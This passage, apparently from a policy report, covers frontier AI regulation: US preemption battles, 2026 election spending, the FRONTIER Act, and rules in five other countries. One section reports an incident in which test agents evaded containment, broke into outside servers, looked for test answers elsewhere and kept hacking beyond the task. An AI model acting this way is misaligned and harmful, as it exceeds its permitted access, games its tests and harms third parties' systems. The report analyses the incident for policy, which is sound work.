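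This objection doesn't apply to a federal law that is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces. Some supporters of preemption wanted to replace state laws with federal rules of this kind. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who later praised SB 53, drafted a model bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that combined federal transparency rules with a three-year bar on state rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a federal law with a duty of care for developers, described in her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

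OpenAI offered less in March 2025, when it answered the White House's request for ideas on a national AI plan. It proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government, which would in return shield them from state laws. This arrangement could produce useful testing, but a company could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a much broader ban into the year's main budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, whether they concerned weapons or hiring tools. The bill set no federal duties for developers in their place. The House passed it by a single vote on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

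In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already asked Congress to drop it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly. He proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

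Senate rules for budget bills exclude measures that have no real effect on spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new fund would have to suspend their AI laws. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, with exceptions for protecting children and artists, but soon decided that these were too weak. She then moved to strike the whole clause, and the Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

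Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause after his compromise failed, and Blackburn later proposed her own national law. But the vote did show that few senators would defend a ban on state laws without a national law to replace them.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time by adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Opponents would have had to vote against the military's budget plans to stop it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that this attempt also failed.

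### Executive Order 14365

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, could not annul SB 53 or any other state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but making federal law is mostly up to Congress. Courts may find that a federal statute displaces state rules because it does so explicitly, because it leaves no room for them, or because a company can't obey both. Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI that could displace state rules in any of these ways. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

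The order used the powers that the president does have over federal lawyers, grants and agencies.

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general was to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It would still have to persuade a court that a law conflicted with an existing statute or with the Constitution, for instance by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states.
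- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, the funds not needed for building networks.
- **Agencies.** In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that existing federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

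Colorado's law, passed in 2024, covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relied on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hurried the change, but Colorado's politicians had their own doubts about the original law and had already postponed it once.

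The administration also pressured individual legislators. Fiefia had proposed a Utah bill that used the same 10^26 threshold as California's and required large developers to publish safety plans. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

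These methods worked better in some states than in others. California kept SB 53, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its audit law the following July.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

Investors and AI executives also tried to influence who would write the laws. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supported light regulation and a single national set of rules. Meta set up its own committees for state elections at about the same time.

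Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The network has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each by the end of the campaign (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

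Supporters of stricter rules answered with a rival network, Public First, which Carson co-founded. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Both networks supported candidates from both parties.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the assemblymember who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown that politicians who write AI laws could face heavy spending against them, but it didn't get an opponent of regulation elected in Bores's place. It is impossible to tell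 from the result whether Bores would have won without the money on both sides.

Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the fight. Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the group had named, said in October that he would not donate again.

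By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, but Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Voters had become angry about data centres and afraid for their jobs, so a candidate might not welcome an AI company's help.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stricter safeguards |
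| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Best-known success | Bores's defeat | The election of Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Best-known failure | Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina | Bores's defeat |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. In South Carolina, where the race was competitive, committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Graham, a Republican senator. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor. He won, then endorsed state AI rules that the network's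 funders opposed.

The elections don't clearly show what voters thought of preemption either, because the landslide that gave Democrats both houses of Congress had many causes and the local anger was mostly about data centres. Still, in an NBC exit poll two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Members of the new Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money than members had in 2025, though blocking a law takes far fewer supporters than passing one.

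### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

After attempts at preemption failed in 2025, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, looked for a Democrat willing to support it in exchange for federal duties for developers. It took him months to persuade Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to LawAI, a legal research group. She wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional abilities in computer security, had moved her.

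The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June 2026, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let licensed auditors examine them every six months. Each violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

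On frontier safety, then, the draft met the objection that preemption means having no rule, but not in every other area. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names two California laws that the draft would have displaced. One requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would have limited such reporting to frontier companies. The other requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate, for which the draft offered voluntary federal standards instead.

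On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They feared that technology companies would use the clause in court against state laws it was never meant to cover. The line between regulating use and regulating development is hard to draw. If a state required companies to test hiring tools for bias before selling them, the state could call this a rule about use, while a company could call it a rule about development.

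#### The bill of July 2026

The sponsors split up the draft because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 23 July they introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the California and New York laws, but is stricter in several ways.

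The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines large developers mainly by their spending, whereas California's SB 53 uses a revenue test. A frontier developer counts as "large" if over three years it spent at least $1 billion on AI development and took in more than $50 million. This would cover some well-funded start-ups that SB 53 largely exempts. Developers would also have to report any theft of a model's parameters, whether or not it hurt anyone.

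Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they followed their own safety plans. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the plans were good enough, which goes further than Illinois's audits. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the assessors wide discretion.

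The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. None of the three state laws gives officials this power. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but could not lower it as training methods improve, which is a weakness.

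Section 9 would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" could still lead to a lawsuit over whether existing state duties survive. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors. The June draft's ban would have ended after three years, but the summary mentions no such limit for Section 9.

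#### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning it would override only state laws that protected people less than the federal one did. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. This removes most of the states' objection, but also most of what the industry wanted from a national rule. Courts might also struggle to decide whether a state law that demanded faster reports but no audits was weaker than the federal one.

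Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

OpenAI had also changed its position. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported, eighteen months after proposing voluntary cooperation. Its call makes a federal law with real duties easier to pass, but leaves open whether states could set stricter rules.

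H.R. 9925 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before new members take their seats in January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a large Democratic majority. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A federal floor would therefore need some Republican support, and Democrats can block any bill that offers only a ban on state laws.

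## What happened in the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Japan and China

All five countries considered binding duties for AI developers between 2023 and 2025. By late 2026, only China and South Korea had duties that an authority could enforce with penalties, and South Korea had suspended most of its fines. Companies' requests are best documented in Canada, but they were not the reason the bill failed there.

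### The United Kingdom

In February 2024, five months before the Labour Party won power, its technology spokesman Peter Kyle said he would replace voluntary safety promises with a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data with the government. Labour's manifesto then promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* reports. The plan would have covered far fewer companies than the EU's AI Act.

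The new government was more cautious in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation. It said only that it would "seek to establish" suitable requirements for these developers. The speech covered more than 35 bills, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), but none was about AI models. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) found it odd that the speech mentioned AI legislation while the accompanying notes listed no such bill.

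Kyle, by then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June 2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill, which would also cover copyright, for a later session of Parliament. That bill had not appeared by late 2026.

Ministers never published a draft, so there were no clauses for companies to attack in public, and it is hard to tell what companies asked for in private. The first delay was reportedly because of Washington, and it suited American developers whether or not they had lobbied for it. Disagreement inside the government is another likely cause. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far rules should go and which risks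 they should address.

By then AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests and into other organisations' systems. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, partly to require the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She thought the reporting rule might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

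*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government went further within days, tabling a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the UK will have gained a power over developers without the frontier law that Labour promised.

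The UK's AI Security Institute has so far relied on developers' consent to test their models, which doesn't guarantee access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining leading American models, and that the institute had only just resumed such tests when Narayan spoke. A British legal right of access might not have helped much, since an American company can't easily comply when its own government forbids it, but it would have let the UK refuse untested models.

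On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The law lacked, for example, statutory access to models, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a dangerous system. Soon afterwards the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI safety. At home he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

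### Canada

Canada came closer to a law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, as one part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the parliamentary committee a set of amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems. In the text from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), a company releasing such a system for the first time would have to:

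- assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could do;
- take measures against harm and biased output, and test whether they worked;
- build in features for human oversight;
- describe the system's abilities, limits and risks in plain language;
- make its "best efforts" to let the public recognise text, images, audio and video that the system had generated;
- have a qualified third party check that it had done all this.

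The company running the system would have to keep watching for risks. If the system caused serious harm, or its safeguards against such harm failed, the company would have to shut it down until it had fixed the problem, and report to a new AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner could audit companies and test their systems. The minister could order a company to withdraw a system that threatened imminent and serious harm.

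Like the European Parliament's text of June 2023, the amendments had no compute threshold to exempt small firms. They also covered the hiring tool, because recruitment was one of seven uses that made a system "high-impact". Anyone offering a model for such systems would have had to look for biased output and reduce it. The final EU Act requires this only if the bias amounts to a systemic risk.

#### What the companies asked for

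Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified before the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology of Canada's House of Commons on 7 February 2024 (*Evidence*, 2024). All four wanted duties tied more closely to risk. Rachel Curran of Meta objected that the rules for general-purpose AI resembled those for truly high-impact systems. She wanted them aligned with international frameworks, including the voluntary commitments companies had made at the White House. That would have left the developers' duties close to what they had already promised.

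Curran's comparison was reasonable, because the amendments required a third-party check before the release of every general-purpose system but not for a high-impact system such as the hiring tool. Checking only the most widely used general-purpose systems would have been easier to justify than checking all of them, even though Canada could have argued that faults in general-purpose systems spread further.

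Nicole Foster of Amazon asked whether autocorrect would count as high-impact when a police officer used it to write a traffic ticket. Read literally, the amendment did cover any AI that helped police in their duties, though the government said low-risk uses would need little effort. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said a restaurant chain's stock-management system would face the same requirements as facial recognition. Her example was weaker, because stock control wasn't among the seven uses and her claim would be true only if the chain used a general-purpose system.

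The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to the committee on 1 March. Like Microsoft and OpenAI in Brussels, it wanted the duties to fall on deployers. It asked that any separate duties on general-purpose systems cover only their highest-risk uses. It also cited the EU's tiered rules as more proportionate, although those rules place some duties on every general-purpose model regardless of its use, which the Chamber opposed.

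The companies also objected to the bill's criminal penalties and the commissioner's power to access a company's computers remotely. The Chamber feared that governments with poor human-rights records would copy this power. The amendments allowed remote access only with the owner's knowledge and for as long as an audit required, but other governments might well leave out those limits.

#### How the bill died

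The committee paused its clause-by-clause review on 29 May 2024 and decided in November to wait until at least February, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and caused every unfinished bill to lapse. Fasken's *Prorogation’s Digital Impact* (2025) reports that three major digital bills lapsed that day, including one on cybersecurity.

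Industry pressure on the amendments is thoroughly documented, but a political crisis unrelated to AI killed the bill. Lobbying could still have mattered earlier by slowing the committee. Amazon had told the committee to take its time, and the Chamber had warned against "rushing ahead". But the bill also contained a contested privacy reform, and the government had caused some of its own trouble. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* reports that many people objected to the lack of consultation with civil society and industry before AIDA appeared. All four companies at the February hearing said nobody had consulted them beforehand.

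The change of administration in Washington helps to explain why the bill did not return. The law professor Geist (2025) saw the prorogation and President Trump's inauguration two weeks later as the end of five years of Canadian digital policy. The government has since turned to narrower rules. In June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34, which would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly" and have protocols for users at risk of suicide or violence. CityNews' *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026) reports that Bill C-36, on privacy, would allow fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still promising in September the regulator that would enforce the bills. Neither bill revives AIDA's duties to test a general-purpose system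 before release.

### South Korea

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of very large AI systems, but leaves the definition of "very large" to a government decree. According to Jie (2026), *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, officials called it the first national law with safety duties for frontier AI. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, so the claim is true only among individual countries.

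The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* also lists as criteria the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. The act has separate rules for AI in sensitive areas and for telling people when they are dealing with AI.

During the public consultation on South Korea's draft AI-law decree, some respondents wanted the government to suspend the duties. The science ministry refused on 24 December 2025 but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The grace period lasts at least a year and covers investigations as well as fines, except after serious harm such as a death or a human-rights violation.

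South Korea's fines are small. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, puts the maximum at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The act fines companies for violations such as failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, or disobeying an order to correct a violation (Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the last two). A developer that skips its risk assessment breaks the law, but it would normally be fined only if it also ignored an order to do one.

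Min thinks the government designed the law to shield companies. According to ministry documents he quotes, the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He also objects that a business using AI need not take separate measures if the original developer has met its obligations. That is a poor rule for a hiring tool that works badly only with one bank's applicants.

Critics of the duties got much of what they wanted in practice, but the timing suggests that the formal consultation was not the cause. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period with its first draft in September, two months before it opened the comment period on its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* on 12 November. Companies may have persuaded officials in earlier talks. The government also had its own reasons to be lenient, since it wrote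 the act to promote the industry as well as regulate it.

### Japan

In February 2024 a project team of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law for the largest foundation models. The government would designate which developers the law covered. Those developers would have to test their models for safety, including through outside experts, share information about risks and report on their compliance. Those that did not comply could face penalties. The duties resembled the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, but they would be compulsory.

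Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The act requires companies to cooperate with government AI policy, and it lets the government investigate when AI violates people's rights and then give guidance. It has no penalties and does not require models to pass a test before release.

Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, preferred guidelines to new statutory duties, and the result was close to what it wanted. This is weak evidence that business changed the government's mind, because the economics ministry had already concluded in 2021 that binding general rules for AI were unnecessary. The party's proposal was an exception to the government's usual approach, and the government returned to that approach.

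### China

China regulated generative AI before the EU did, but mainly to control the content it generates. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published draft rules on 11 April 2023 and invited comments for a month. The final measures were published in July and took effect on 15 August. They relaxed most of the draft requirements that would have been expensive or impossible for developers to meet.

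| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that don't serve the public | No express exemption | Exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
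| Users' identity | Require real names | No separate requirement |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fine; penalties under existing laws, or suspension of the service |

Developers needed changes to rules such as the one on accuracy, because no company could guarantee that every answer from a language model was true. The regulator kept the rules that mattered most politically. Output must still uphold "core socialist values", and the company offering the service is still legally responsible for that output as its producer.

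The internet regulator did not publish the comments it received, so outsiders can't match a changed clause to a company's request. Chun and colleagues describe Chinese AI rules as the product of repeated exchanges among officials, academics, companies, start-ups and think tanks. But the government's economic planners, like companies, had an interest in softer rules. The regulator wrote the draft alone, while seven bodies, including the state planning commission and the science ministry, issued the final text. Their involvement may explain the changes just as well as lobbying does.

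### Duties in force in late 2026

The table leaves out general laws, such as those on privacy, that also apply to AI companies.

| Country | Binding duties for AI developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | None |
| Canada | None specific to general-purpose models | None |
| South Korea | Identify, assess and reduce the risks of systems above 10^26 operations that meet the other criteria; tell users about AI and label its output | Up to 30 million won; fines mostly suspended until at least January 2027 |
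| Japan | Cooperate with government AI policy | None |
| China | For public services: use lawful training data, label generated images and video, and stop unlawful output; security assessment and registration of algorithms if the service could influence public opinion | Penalties under existing laws, or suspension of the service |

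## Does the danger lie in the model, and which models should be covered?

Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul all had to decide whether a model can be dangerous before anyone chooses a use for it. Those who thought so needed a way to identify the dangerous models, and most chose the amount of computation used in training. By late 2026 the evidence on both questions was much better than in 2023, when the main positions formed.

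### Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, able to take many steps on their own with software tools, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got past this barrier and broke into parts of the company's own research network. They also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

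The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. No customer had given it a task, and no other company had built a product on it. OpenAI had set the agents 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that its models had never solved. Of the exercises the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198. Stuck agents began looking for answers on other organisations' systems. Many kept hacking after finding an answer because they reasoned, in writing, that it was not enough to pass the test. The extra hacking did not improve their scores.

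The behaviour had begun in May, during training. One OpenAI team noticed some of it late that month, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several such signs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

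Rules that apply only once a company puts AI to a sensitive use would not have covered any of this. A defender of such rules could reply that breaking into computers is already illegal, but anti-hacking laws generally punish people who break in on purpose, and OpenAI writes that no human directed these actions. A better reply is that OpenAI did choose a use when it ran hacking tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. That reply supports a rule about how companies handle their own models, which is a kind of use rule, though not the kind Microsoft and OpenAI asked for in Brussels.

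The incident also complicates the case for compulsory tests before release, because the harm happened during a pre-release test. New York's original RAISE bill would have banned the deployment of a dangerous model, but it didn't count testing as deployment. SB 1047 came closer to addressing this kind of harm. It would have required developers to have security measures and a way to shut the model down before training began, though a shutdown would help only if the company noticed the activity.

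In Europe, the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks extends to a model's development. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis finding that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that developers' practical duties for such systems remain undeveloped.

The evidence is limited, partly because OpenAI supplied most of it about itself. The research firms METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The conditions were also unusual, since the exercises called for hacking and the agents most involved used a huge amount of computation. But one model's peculiarities can't explain everything, because agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced part of the break-in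 and copied private test data into a public dataset.

### Dangerous abilities and everyday harm

OpenAI concluded that its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards stop them. It also predicted that other developers' models, including open ones, would soon match them. This prediction seems plausible, because *Data Insights*, a series from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

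A model capable of harm may not cause much of it. That month, Epoch AI also found that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only a few months, and a survey of individuals could miss attacks on companies.

The July incident is poor evidence about biological weapons. An agent can break into a server entirely through software, but making a pathogen takes people, materials and a laboratory. Somebody would have to choose to use the model for that purpose, so the case for regulating the model rests on how much extra help it might give that person.

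Some sceptics of regulation have come to accept that the models themselves pose risks. After the 2026 incidents, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the cybersecurity, biological and loss-of-control risks of frontier models "very much real" and said that existing government institutions were poorly equipped to evaluate them.

Most everyday harms depend on how AI is applied. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend special rules for the largest models, but want bias in hiring, education and public services addressed mainly where organisations use AI, with some duties on the model as well. They add that copyright and privacy problems can arise with a model of any size.

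One well-documented case is enough to show that harm can occur before a model's release, which settles that part of the dispute. We still don't know how much of the total harm starts before release. To find out, regulators could require every developer to report serious incidents and near misses, including those in internal tests, and record the cause of each. If nearly all the serious cases over several years resulted from deployers' decisions, rules on use plus ordinary laboratory security would probably be enough. A controlled trial would provide better evidence on biological misuse. Some novices would work on a harmless stand-in task with a model, and others with only the internet. If the first group did much better, and other trials found the same, opponents of model rules would have difficulty explaining the result away.

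### The case for counting computation

Government and industry mostly agree that the law should recognise the most advanced systems as a distinct class, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. They disagree about how to identify those systems.

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of using training computation to decide which models to regulate. More computation tends to reduce a model's average error, lower error tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. Because each of these relationships is imprecise, they call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still support using it because the alternatives are harder to measure early. Developers already estimate their computation before training, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that uses less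 computation to avoid regulation, with the same methods, gets a weaker model.

Training costs also rise with computation. By one rather optimistic estimate, renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise cites as an advantage that the measure automatically exempts smaller developers.

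Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter. A company whose model crosses it would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, without presuming that every such platform is harmful.

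How much a bad proxy matters depends on what the law requires of the models it covers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the duty is only to register a model, a mistake just means unnecessary paperwork for some company. A ban on release would need a much better measure of danger. By this reasoning, a compute threshold suits SB 53, which requires disclosure, better than SB 1047, which could have required a developer to withhold a model. But even SB 1047 used compute only to determine which developers had to do a risk assessment, and based the decision about withholding a model on that assessment.

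These arguments concern models that the threshold covers by mistake. The threshold can also miss a dangerous model, and then nobody is required to check that model for dangers.

### How many models have crossed the lines

Corporate Europe Observatory said in March 2024 that only GPT-4 exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but Epoch AI's later estimates of models' training computation, based on public information, make that very doubtful. If the claim had been right, the Act's heavier duties would have applied to almost nobody. The table lists the models most relevant to the claim, along with the first two above 10^26.

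| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
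| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |

Some of these figures are rough. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's computation from its test scores, and in checks on models with known computation, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, Claude 3 Opus could have used only 0.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Inflection's own figure puts its model at the threshold, not over it. But even with that error, Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have used 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory was therefore probably wrong when it wrote, though it had less information than Epoch AI has now.

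Mistral's case matters for the argument about European challengers because the company's fear of growing into the higher tier was justified almost at once. Its February 2024 model was close to the threshold and may have crossed it, and Epoch AI puts the successor, Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25.

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first known model above 10^26, the American threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a more cautious estimate of 10 and a more aggressive one of 80, and over 200 by 2030.

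Nobody outside the companies and their regulators can say whether this projection is proving accurate, because developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much computation they used in training. OpenAI describes the model behind the July incident only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk should eventually give a better count for Europe than estimates from test scores.

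If the projection is roughly right, a law meant for a handful of models will cover hundreds unless legislators raise the threshold. It would still cover far fewer companies than models, since one developer may release several models a year.

### What the count leaves out

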